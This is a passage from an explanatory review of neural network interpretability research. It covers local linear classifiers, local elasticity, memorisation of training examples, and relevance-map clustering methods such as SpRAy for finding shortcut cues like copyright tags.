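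Sudjianto and colleagues measured this agreement directly with a transfer test, applying the local classifier of each of the largest regions to the entire training set. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

On the concentric circles, the local classifiers failed outside their own regions. The classifier of the second-largest region scored 0.916 in that region but 0.496 on the whole data set. This is expected, because a straight line that separates the circles on one side misclassifies points on the opposite side.

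The home loans gave the opposite result. The local classifier of each of the 16 largest regions scored higher on the whole data set than inside its own region. The classifier of the largest region, for example, scored 0.834 on the whole data set and 0.791 on its own cases. One likely reason is that borrowers in the same region resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. These classifiers had apparently captured a relation that held for most borrowers, such as a lower risk of default for people with better credit scores.

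Both networks consist exactly of local linear classifiers, but only those from the circles network fail when applied in other regions. This failure rules out a single global linear rule, but not a global rule of another form. For example, a threshold on distance from the centre separates the two concentric circles, and no linear classifier can express that rule.

### Merging many classifiers into a few

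If many local classifiers are redundant, a smaller number should be able to replace them. Sudjianto and colleagues join neighbouring regions whose local weights and constants are similar, then add any small leftover groups to a larger group nearby. Finally, they fit a new linear model to the training examples in each group. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions, with performance measured on test data.

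| Data | Average number of groups | Original network | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (AUC) | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Credit applications (AUC) | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| House prices (squared error, lower is better) | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| A wave of changing frequency (squared error) | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 |

On the credit applications, one or two linear models did as well as the network, which had thousands of regions. On the circles and the wave, about ten linear models did noticeably worse than the network. On the home loans, the method reduced 62 regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839.

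Merging removed most of the regions, but the three remaining groups of loans were still quite different. The largest, with 85 per cent of the cases, included both borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who did not, and its main factors were the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In a second group, where 90 per cent defaulted, the most important factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. The model for this group scored 0.680 on its own cases but 0.584 on all cases, so it transferred poorly.

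Sattelberg and colleagues used k-means to merge the local classifiers of four MNIST networks. This algorithm sorts items into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its average. They clustered the local weights for each digit separately. To classify a test image, they computed its exact local weights with the original network, found the nearest cluster average for each digit, and replaced the exact weights with those averages. The table gives the percentage of test images labelled correctly.

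| Clusters per digit | One hidden layer | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

The simplest network comes closest to having one linear rule, since a single average per digit labels 86.8 per cent of the images correctly. With one average, the two large networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, perform about as badly as guessing. Inception recovers almost all of its accuracy with ten averages, but ResNet with 10,000 averages still makes nearly six times as many errors as the original network.

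Using ten clusters per digit simplifies the network less than it seems to. The method chooses a cluster separately for each of the ten digits, which allows up to 10¹⁰ combinations. It also needs the original network to make these choices, because it uses an image's exact local weights to find the nearest averages. In the gated formula, this simplifies the specialists but leaves the gate unchanged. Part of Inception's recovery may come from the gate, since the choice of cluster can itself carry information about the digit.

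Both merging studies also compare their results with the correct labels instead of the network's own answers. These scores are only indirect evidence of fidelity, because a merged model can equal the network's accuracy while making different mistakes. The merged model may differ more from the network in the study by Sudjianto and colleagues, because their method fits new linear models to the data instead of averaging the network's own.

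Local classifiers are also somewhat similar across networks. Sattelberg and colleagues fitted a linear transformation that turns one network's local weights into approximations of another's. Classifiers converted from ResNet to Inception labelled 98.4 per cent of test images correctly, and those converted from Inception to the simplest network labelled 88.7 per cent correctly. They caution that some similarity is expected because all four networks learned the same task, and that small differences in accuracy could hide important differences in method.

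### Whether region boundaries follow meaning

Clusters of regions could help explain a network if the inputs in each cluster shared a meaning. Black and colleagues propose such clusters of neighbouring regions as the basic unit for describing a network, an approach they call the polytope lens. They usually apply it to a hidden layer, treating its activations as the inputs to the rest of the network.

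Researchers recorded which units were on for each of many tokens in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and clustered the patterns by how many units differed between them. Some clusters in early layers grouped nearly identical tokens, such as "http" and "https". Some in later layers grouped expressions with related meanings, such as different terms for patients in medical trials. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, so these patterns only approximate linear regions.

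Clusters of the activations themselves were just as easy to interpret in many cases. The meaningful groups therefore show that related inputs have similar activations, but not that the boundaries between regions separate the groups. Black and colleagues also found that many individual directions in the activations had a consistent meaning across the regions of a layer, which suggests that the regions share features.

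A more basic objection is that any ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its inputs into regions, so their existence is not evidence of learning. Qi and colleagues' untrained network had many more regions than the same network after training on 10,000 random labels. The polytope lens can reveal something learned only if training places the boundaries in meaningful positions.

Black and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1, an image classifier, and used an untrained copy for comparison. They measured how densely boundaries lie between two images by counting the units whose state differed and dividing by the distance between the images' activations. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The untrained copy showed no such difference, which weakens the objection. The difference in the trained network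 was statistically clear but small, and it was larger in layers closer to the output.

They were less successful in predicting that a network's answer would change where the boundaries were dense. They tested this by multiplying an image's activations by larger and smaller numbers. Boundary density peaked when they shrank the activations to about half their size, and untrained networks had no such peak. But the predicted class also changed often when they enlarged the activations, where boundaries were sparse, so boundary density is an unreliable guide to where the network's answer changes.

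Language models pose a further problem because they normalise their activations before each step. Rescaling activations keeps their direction but could move them into a different region, which should favour features based on direction. The two accounts are compatible in the special case where all the boundaries pass through the origin, because rescaling then never moves activations across a boundary and direction alone determines the region.

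Clusters also do not separate the concepts they combine. A cluster might contain photographs of ducks on sunny days without showing which units respond to the duck and which to the sunshine. Black and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet know how to break regions into features that people can understand independently.

### Whether a class forms one connected region

The network's decision regions can be in one piece or several, because each can combine parts of many activation regions. An activation region is convex, so it is always in one piece. If the decision region for "horse" were in hundreds of separate pieces, each around a few training photographs, that region would look much like a collection of local rules.

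A network with two hidden units can already produce separate pieces. In the exclusive-or problem, which Sattelberg and colleagues also use as an illustration, each input is −1 or 1 and the answer is positive when the two inputs differ. With weights chosen for this example, the score

s = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1

solves it. The positive class is a single band where x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The negative class has two pieces, one on each side of the band, and no path joins them without crossing it. Yet one rule covers both: the answer is negative whenever the absolute value of x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The folding described by Montúfar and colleagues can produce the same effect on a larger scale, when a network maps separate areas to the same values and then applies one computation to all of them.

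Conversely, a connected region can contain inputs that the network classifies using different evidence. For example, the invented tag-and-shape classifier has a flat boundary, so its "horse" region is connected if both features can take intermediate values.

Connectedness is also hard to test in a real image classifier. If an unbroken path of images all labeled "horse" joins two images, they lie in the same connected piece of the "horse" region. Failing to find such a path is only weak evidence that they lie in different pieces, because the straight line between two images may leave the region while a winding path stays inside it.

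## How training fits small groups of examples

In a network trained on MNIST, nearly every image can have its own activation region, so the regions alone do not show which examples the network treats alike. Training provides another kind of evidence. Each training step changes the weights slightly, based on one or a few examples. If the network were a set of separate local rules, a step computed from a photograph of a cat should change its predictions on similar cats but not on lorries.

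### How far one training step spreads

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, call this behaviour local elasticity and measure it by comparing two changes. Let f(x, w) be the network's output for input x when its weights are w, and let w⁺ be the weights after one training step on x. For another input x′, the measure is

S(x, x′) = |f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|.

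Suppose a training step on one cat raises the output for that cat from 0.40 to 0.50, for a second cat from 0.30 to 0.36, and for a lorry from 0.10 to 0.11. Then S is 0.6 for the second cat and 0.1 for the lorry. A network is locally elastic if S falls gradually as x′ becomes less similar to x.

He and Su first tested this on artificial data, including two classes of points on curves that wind around a ring. For pairs of points in the same class, they compared S with the distance between the points along the curve. The correlation was −0.97 for a ReLU network and −0.48 for a linear network of the same size, which has no ReLUs and so computes a single linear function. On a second data set, made of folded surfaces, the correlations were −0.92 and −0.14.

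Activation patterns account for part of the difference. For a linear network, He and Su derive the ratio of the two changes as

(x·x′ + 1) / (x·x + 1),

where x·x′ is the sum of the products of matching features. For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and random weights, the ratio is approximately the same fraction multiplied by the share of the units on at x that are also on at x′. Take x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1). The linear ratio is 1/2. With random weights, about two-thirds of the units on at x are also on at x′, so the ReLU ratio is about 1/3. The fewer units two inputs share, the less a step on one affects the other.

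The effect does not depend on units switching on and off, however. Sigmoid units, which respond smoothly and never turn fully off, gave a correlation of −0.99 on the ring data. Training also seems to make networks more local than they are with their random starting weights. According to *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), models based on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, are more locally elastic than linear models but far less so than real networks.

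The evidence from real images is weaker. He and Su trained a network to separate 5s and 8s, treated as one class, from 3s and 9s. They recorded how each training step on a 5 or an 8 affected the other 5s and 8s, then used those effects to sort the images into two clusters. The clusters matched the digits for 75.9 per cent of the images, compared with 50.4 per cent when they clustered the pixels directly. When they replaced the 3s and 9s with other digits, the match fell to between 51.2 and 60.6 per cent. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best result was 63.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Their test on a large ImageNet classifier is hard to interpret. They conclude that training steps on tabby cats affected tiger cats more than warplanes, but they report a higher average similarity for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4).

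*Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a revised version of the measure that detects more sharply whether a step mainly changes predictions within the same class. The paper also found that in regression, where the network predicts a number, the original measure changes rapidly at first and then stays large, so a step late in training can still have wide effects.

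Training on one example can also change predictions for other classes. In an MNIST experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), one training step on a "4" hardly changed the predictions for a "0", but it made the network more likely to misclassify a "9", which looks more like a "4".

He and Su compare neural networks to nearest-neighbour methods, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples. Nearest-neighbour classification is one short procedure that applies everywhere, but each training example affects only the labels of nearby inputs. Evidence of local elasticity therefore doesn't show whether a network is a collection of local rules or a single global rule.

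### Memorised examples and the images they help

A single training step has a small, temporary effect. One can find out what an example contributes to the finished network by training without it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines an example's memorisation score as the probability that the network labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out. Both probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

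Suppose 950 of 1,000 networks trained with an unusual photograph of a bee label it correctly, but only 200 of 1,000 trained without it do. The photograph's score is then 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A typical photograph of a bee might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because networks can already learn how to label it from the other bee photographs.

The influence score applies the same subtraction to a test photograph. If training on the unusual bee raises the chance of a correct answer on a test photograph from 0.45 to 0.80, the bee's influence on that photograph is 0.35.

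Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data, so every example was present in some runs and absent from others. Leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. They used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images, or 36 per cent, had memorisation scores above 0.25, and on ImageNet about 32 per cent scored 0.3 or more. The high scorers included unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabelled images. Removing the memorised 32 per cent of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random 32 per cent. As a group, the memorised images therefore contributed only slightly more to accuracy than a random sample of the same size.

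Some memorised training images had a large influence on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images helped | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
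| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Helped by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained again. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06 to 73.52. The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so there was almost no net loss elsewhere. This comes close to removing one rule without disturbing the others, although the experimenters changed the training data rather than a trained network.

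Feldman attributes memorisation to the long tail of rare subgroups in natural data, such as animals photographed from an odd angle. When a subgroup appears only once in the training set, the network has to memorise that example to do well on the subgroup's other members. It cannot distinguish a lone member of a useful subgroup from a mislabelled image, so it memorises both.

Most of the paired images were visibly alike, which supports this account. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are less informative, because they were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series, and a rule for recognising one of those need not cover much of a subgroup. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar objects from different sources.

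A training example can have its own activation region without being memorised. MNIST images rarely share a region, yet Feldman and Zhang found little memorisation on MNIST, where each digit has thousands of fairly uniform examples.

### Images whose labels change when a network shrinks

If rare cases depend on capacity that common cases do not need, making the network smaller should harm the rare cases first. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues tested this by pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero during training. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels. They then listed the test images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' most common answer.

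Pruning 90 per cent of the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.68 to 72.60 per cent but changed the networks' most common answer on 10.27 per cent of the test images. These images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which labelled only 39.81 per cent of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged that 43.55 per cent of the affected images required a choice between closely related classes, compared with 8.9 per cent of the others. About 59 per cent of the affected images showed several objects, and 20 per cent had a label that was wrong or could not be determined from the picture.

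Hooker and colleagues suggest that unpruned networks use most of their capacity on such unusual examples. In their experiments, storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65 per cent but changed the most common answer on 2,019 images. Pruning 30 per cent of the weights changed it on 1,819. A simpler explanation may be that many of these images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance moves them across it, whether or not the network has a special rule for them.

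### Local effects and local storage

Removing training images shows that their effects on behaviour can be narrow, but it does not show that the network stores what it learned from each image in a separate place. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 hidden features, each equal to +1 or −1. A training step changes every weight by 0.001, in the direction that raises the output for one input. The output for an input with identical features rises by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The output for an unrelated input that matches on half the features stays the same, because the changes cancel. The effect is local even though the change is spread over every weight. By contrast, changing the output's constant term alters only one number but shifts the output for every input.

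Feldman and Zhang found evidence that networks memorise mostly in their earlier layers, not in their last layers as researchers had long suspected. When they trained only a new last layer on features from a finished network, 38 CIFAR-100 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested whether memorisation is confined to particular layers. They randomly gave 10 per cent of the training images wrong labels, which the network could fit only by memorising them. After training, they reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the rest, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, although the retraining had not included them. The other layers must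 therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels. Layer tests on unusual but correctly labelled images also failed to locate memorisation in particular layers.

Experiments on individual units gave a different result. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important units for one image, one at a time, until the network's prediction changed. In convolutional layers, each unit was a whole channel, the output of one filter across the image. Changing the prediction took 5.1 units on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Removing the units for a mislabelled image also did less harm to the network's performance on the rest of the training set. For both kinds of image, the units were spread across several layers, mostly the same ones.

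The low count of five units could mean either that the network used a small local rule or that its answer was fragile. Everything else the network has learned about cats works against calling one particular cat a lorry, so a slight disturbance may be enough to restore "cat". Training showed signs of this conflict, because in every layer the average weight changes computed from the mislabelled images pointed almost opposite to those computed from the other images.

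Maini and colleagues also imposed separate storage using "example-tied dropout", which keeps some units always active and activates others only when the network trains on the particular examples assigned to them. Switching off the assigned units after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 training images from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised test accuracy from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, and most of the newly missed images were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original data. As with the gated experts of 1991, the designers created the separation, so its success does not show that ordinary training produces it.

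### Memorisation in language models

Results from language models are more complicated. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained models on 12 language classification tasks with some labels deliberately changed, and found that how the models memorised those labels depended on the task. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried to confine memorisation to separate neurons by letting repeated text change one set and all other text change another. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. Removing the memorisation neurons also harmed its predictions on new text more and more as training went on, so the separation was incomplete.

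Studies of verbatim recall, in which a model reproduces a passage word for word, also disagree about which layers are responsible. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts research that points to the early layers with research that reduced recall by switching off attention in the highest layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) hypothesises that early layers prepare the memorised text and later layers turn it into output, which would reconcile the two findings. The later step seems to be general, because the probability of the next token also rises sharply in late layers for text the model has not memorised.

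In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorised passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. On average, simulated training steps on other text had almost no effect on memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer in the training data. The same steps weakened the memorisation of more frequent passages, which suggests that the model needed repetition to keep them. Rare passages therefore come closer to being independent of other text, as separate local rules would require.

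Their ablations, however, suggest that the network does not have a separate rule for each memorised passage. Setting well under one in a thousand of its weights to zero left a one-billion-parameter Pythia model unable to reproduce almost any of the memorised passages in the sample, while its predictions on comparison text changed little. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head could have the same effect. The ability to recite was therefore concentrated in a small part of the network, and many passages depended on that same part.

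Facts about particular people and things may be more separable. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) used questions about an entity's different attributes to search for neurons tied to that entity, and tested whether those neurons also responded to its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. It found early-layer neurons that behave like compact access points for some entities but not all. Even where such a neuron exists, other mechanisms may contribute.

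## Groups of inputs classified on different evidence

Training experiments show which examples affect one another, but researchers use attribution methods to find which parts of a photograph determine its label. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the wheelhouse contributed most to a network's "ship" score in some photographs, and the sails or the bow did in others. Averaging the explanations for ships shows only that the centre of the image matters. Sorting them into groups preserves the differences, and each group suggests a possible prediction strategy. If each strategy were a separate rule, these groups would be good candidates for the local classifiers that the hypothesis proposes.

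### How relevance propagation scores each pixel

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class's score among the input features. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to unit j, and unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then unit i receives

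Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Suppose that a "horse" score of 4 comes from two hidden units, which contribute 3 and 1, and that all constants are zero. The first unit responds to one pixel in the mane and one in the ear. The mane pixel contributes twice as much, so it receives 2 and the ear pixel receives 1. The second unit responds only to a pixel in a copyright tag, so that pixel receives 1. The three pixel scores add up to the original 4. A relevance map shows such scores plotted over the photograph.

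LRP divides the network's score among the input pixels, while gradient methods measure how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. The two can give quite different results. LRP also has several versions, so a relevance map depends on the chosen formula as well as the network. For their image network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version that weights positive and negative contributions differently.

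### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

Nobody can compare thousands of relevance maps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them in four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Normalise the maps to the same size and shape. The main experiments used grids of 20 × 20 values, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
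3. Cluster the maps spectrally, which means linking each map to its nearest neighbours and looking for groups with few links between them.
4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigengap, a sudden jump in a list of numbers calculated from the links.

The numbers in the last step are the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, in ascending order. W holds the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and D is a diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group of maps that has no links to the rest.

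If four maps form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros mean there are two groups. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. All four maps are now connected, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. If the groups overlap heavily, there is no clear jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of L, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable.

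### A copyright tag and a padded border

The best-known result comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that applies a linear classifier to a long list of statistics about small patches of each image. The two found horses almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

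SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for "horse". In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian events. In the other two, one of portrait images and one of landscape images, it lay on a copyright tag that appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Since both depended on the same tag, the four clusters represent at most three kinds of evidence.

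The photographs did not separate into such groups when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered them directly, so the clusters reflect something about the classifier and not just similarities between the pictures. Editing the images confirmed that the tag mattered. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the researchers removed the tag, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow.

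Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network, and its relevance maps for horses formed a single cluster. The horse example is therefore not evidence that a neural network uses several strategies for one class.

The network did have distinct clusters for "aeroplane". In one of them, much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by copying its border pixels, which often produced plain blue strips when the aeroplane was in flight. Every other way of making the images square lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs. Padding with random noise lowered it most, while padding with plain sky blue had a much smaller effect. On photographs of other objects, a plain border of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score.

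### Larger data sets and less obvious cues

Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the eigenvalues of 20 classes by hand, which is impractical for ImageNet's thousand. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to data of that size by ranking the classes automatically. They clustered each class's maps in several ways and, for each clustering, calculated how far apart the clusters lay relative to the spread within them. The average was the class's separability score. People inspected the highest-scoring classes first.

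A high score only means that a class is worth checking. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a feature is a Clever Hans cue or a legitimate one often takes knowledge of the subject.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives a simple example of two clusters. Half of the handwritten 0s in a data set were red, and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the 0s into two clear clusters, which Delzer and Bender interpret as two strategies, one based on colour and the other on shape.

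They then tested SpRAy on five two-class data sets, each with a misleading cue that usually matched the class. In the "symmetric" versions, 98 per cent of the images in each class followed the pattern, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the "asymmetric" versions, the cue was evenly distributed in one class. After training a network, they used SpRAy to split each class into images with the cue and images without it, which gave four groups. The table shows the range of accuracy across these groups for selected versions.

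| Images | Misleading cue | Correctly sorted images per group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small squares, symmetric | Brightness of the background | 81.8 to 100 |
| Tissue with or without cancer, asymmetric | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 64.5 to 99.8 |
| Ovarian follicles at two stages, original data | Size of the follicle | 63.4 to 96.5 |
| Smiling or unsmiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0 to 99.4 |
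| People with or without blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable clusters |

Only 20 per cent of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy identified as having a bold watermark actually had one, the lowest proportion of any case. SpRAy also formed some clusters based on something other than the intended cue, such as a black bar that covered part of a few tissue images, or the background colour in images of faces.

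Even the better results needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender usually outlined clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, already knowing which cue to look for. The results also depended strongly on the layer from which they took the relevance scores and on the plotting method. One method often split the majority group into several clusters, while another tended to arrange the same images along a continuous range.

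These tests were deliberately difficult, since they included very few exceptions and the cues were often subtle. SpRAy may do better when each group is larger. But the number of clusters can't be a reliable count of a network's rules if it changes with the plot.

### Several prototypes for each class

Pixel relevance maps can miss cues that overlap in the image, such as an object's colour and texture. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) instead calculate the relevance of hidden-layer units, which they treat as detectors of concepts such as "feather" or "red". Researchers similarly cluster the contributions of a language model's components.

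Their method describes each class as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

p(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here ν is the list of concept relevances for one image, μᵢ is the centre of distribution i, Σᵢ describes its spread, and the weights λᵢ add up to one. Dreyer and colleagues call each centre a prototype, treat it as a typical prediction strategy, and illustrate it with the training image closest to it.

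A new prediction belongs to the prototype under which its relevances are most likely. Subtracting the prototype's relevances μᵢ from the prediction's relevances ν shows what is unusual about the prediction. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.5 for "feather", 0.3 for "red" and 0.2 for "water", and a new photograph has 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The differences are 0, −0.2 and +0.2, so this prediction depends less on "red" and more on "water" than is typical for the prototype.

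On ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found prototypes for different types of hen and for polar bears in different habitats. Other prototypes showed problems in the data, such as tigers labelled as "tiger cat" and buses labelled as "passenger car". Some pointed to possible shortcuts, including dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences.

The researcher chooses the number of prototypes beforehand, so that number is not a finding about the network. The method assumes that the relevances form clusters, and a mixture with five components will produce five prototypes even if the data form one continuous cloud. The prototypes also share concepts, which counts against treating them as independent rules. The prototypes for two bird classes, brambling and robin, were 80 per cent similar, partly because both relied on orange-brown colouring.

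### One rule can produce two clusters

Suppose a classifier gives the positive class whenever x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. The inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both score 0.5. The basic LRP formula scales the contributions of x₁ and x₂ to add up to the score, which gives relevances of (0.45, 0.05) for the first input and (0.05, 0.45) for the second. The relevances for many inputs close to these two points would therefore form two tight clusters and produce a clear eigengap. Yet this classifier, like the invented tag-and-shape classifier, has a single rule, and the two clusters arise only because the inputs differ.

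The rule max(x₁, x₂) − 0.4 uses only the stronger of the two cues. It also gives both inputs a score of 0.5, and their contributions again form two clusters. Unlike the sum, however, this rule consists of two specialists, x₁ − 0.4 and x₂ − 0.4, with a gate that selects the larger score. Each specialist fails on the other's input, where it scores −0.3. Clustering the contributions therefore cannot distinguish this gated rule from the sum.

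Local weights can distinguish the sum from the gated rule. The sum has weights (1, 1) at both inputs, whereas the gated rule has (1, 0) at one and (0, 1) at the other. But local weights that differ between inputs do not prove that there are several rules, as the concentric circles example showed.

The horse classifier is a real example of one rule with several clusters. It is a Fisher vector classifier, which converts an image into patch statistics and then calculates the "horse" score as a weighted sum, with the same weights for every image. The four clusters arise because some photographs contain a tag, some contain hurdles, and others show only the horse and rider.

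Delzer and Bender's squares may be an example in a neural network. The correct class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background. These two values largely define each image, so Delzer and Bender could generate images across the full range of both and record the network's answers. The network trained on the symmetric version based its answers almost entirely on the background. It was right only 51.1 per cent of the time on a balanced test set, about as often as guessing. Even so, the maps for each class formed two clusters that closely matched bright and dark backgrounds.

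The example is not entirely clear-cut, because the smaller clusters may partly reflect memorisation. They consist mostly of the few training images whose background matched the wrong class. The network labelled all its training images correctly, so it must have fitted these exceptions using something other than the background.

### Interventions that could separate the cases

Changing a cue and measuring the score reveals more than clustering does, but the result depends on which image is used. The table shows three tests of x₁ on the two invented rules, with 0.1 as the level of an absent cue.

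| Test | Change to the input | Score under x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | Score under max(x₁, x₂) − 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 to −0.3 | 0.5 to −0.3 |
| Add it where both cues are absent | (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1) | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Add it to the other group | (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.9) | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 0.5 |

The first two tests confirm that the cue matters but give the same results for both rules. Only adding the cue to the other group distinguishes the rules, and an experimenter has to compare scores to see the difference, because the class stays positive under both.

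The copyright-tag experiments correspond to the first two tests. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from horse photographs and pasted it onto a photograph of a car, which had neither a tag nor a horse. The third test would be to paste the tag onto a photograph that the classifier already recognises by its horse and rider. If the classifier adds the two kinds of evidence together, the "horse" score should rise.

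Lapuschkin and colleagues show two aeroplane photographs in which adding a sky-blue border slightly raised the aeroplane score, although the colour did not match the background. The border's relevance became stronger or appeared for the first time. Replacing the border with noise lowered the score but left the relevance at the centre almost unchanged. Both results suggest that the border adds to the evidence from the aeroplane, as it would under a single additive rule. But the increases were marginal, and two photographs are too few to establish whether the classifier follows such a rule.

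The coloured digits would suit the same test, but Delzer and Bender use them only to illustrate SpRAy. Under an additive rule, painting a white 0 red should add the colour's full effect to its score, whereas under a gated rule it should raise the score only if colour is the stronger cue.

Ablating the units that detect a cue can show whether two cues depend on separate units, but not whether the network adds the cues or chooses between them. Suppose separate hidden units detect x₁ and x₂, and an experimenter fixes the first at 0.1. The score of (0.9, 0.1) falls to −0.3 and that of (0.1, 0.9) stays at 0.5, whichever of the two rules the network uses. If a single unit computed x₁ + x₂ instead, setting it to zero would give both inputs −0.5. An experimenter may therefore be able to remove one cue without affecting the other group of inputs, even when the network uses only one rule.

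Anders and colleagues use a related method to correct models. They find the direction in a layer's activations that best separates images with the cue from images without it. For every image, they then shift the activations along that direction to the average for images without the cue. They illustrate the method with logistic regression, which applies one linear rule to all inputs. The correction removes the cue's influence and leaves the model's output for clean examples unchanged, but it relies on the strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to the cue's direction.

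Delzer and Bender applied this correction to their networks. On the symmetric squares, average accuracy across the four groups rose from 51.1 to 78.6 per cent. They also retrained the corrected networks for up to 100 passes through the data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to removing the cue alone.

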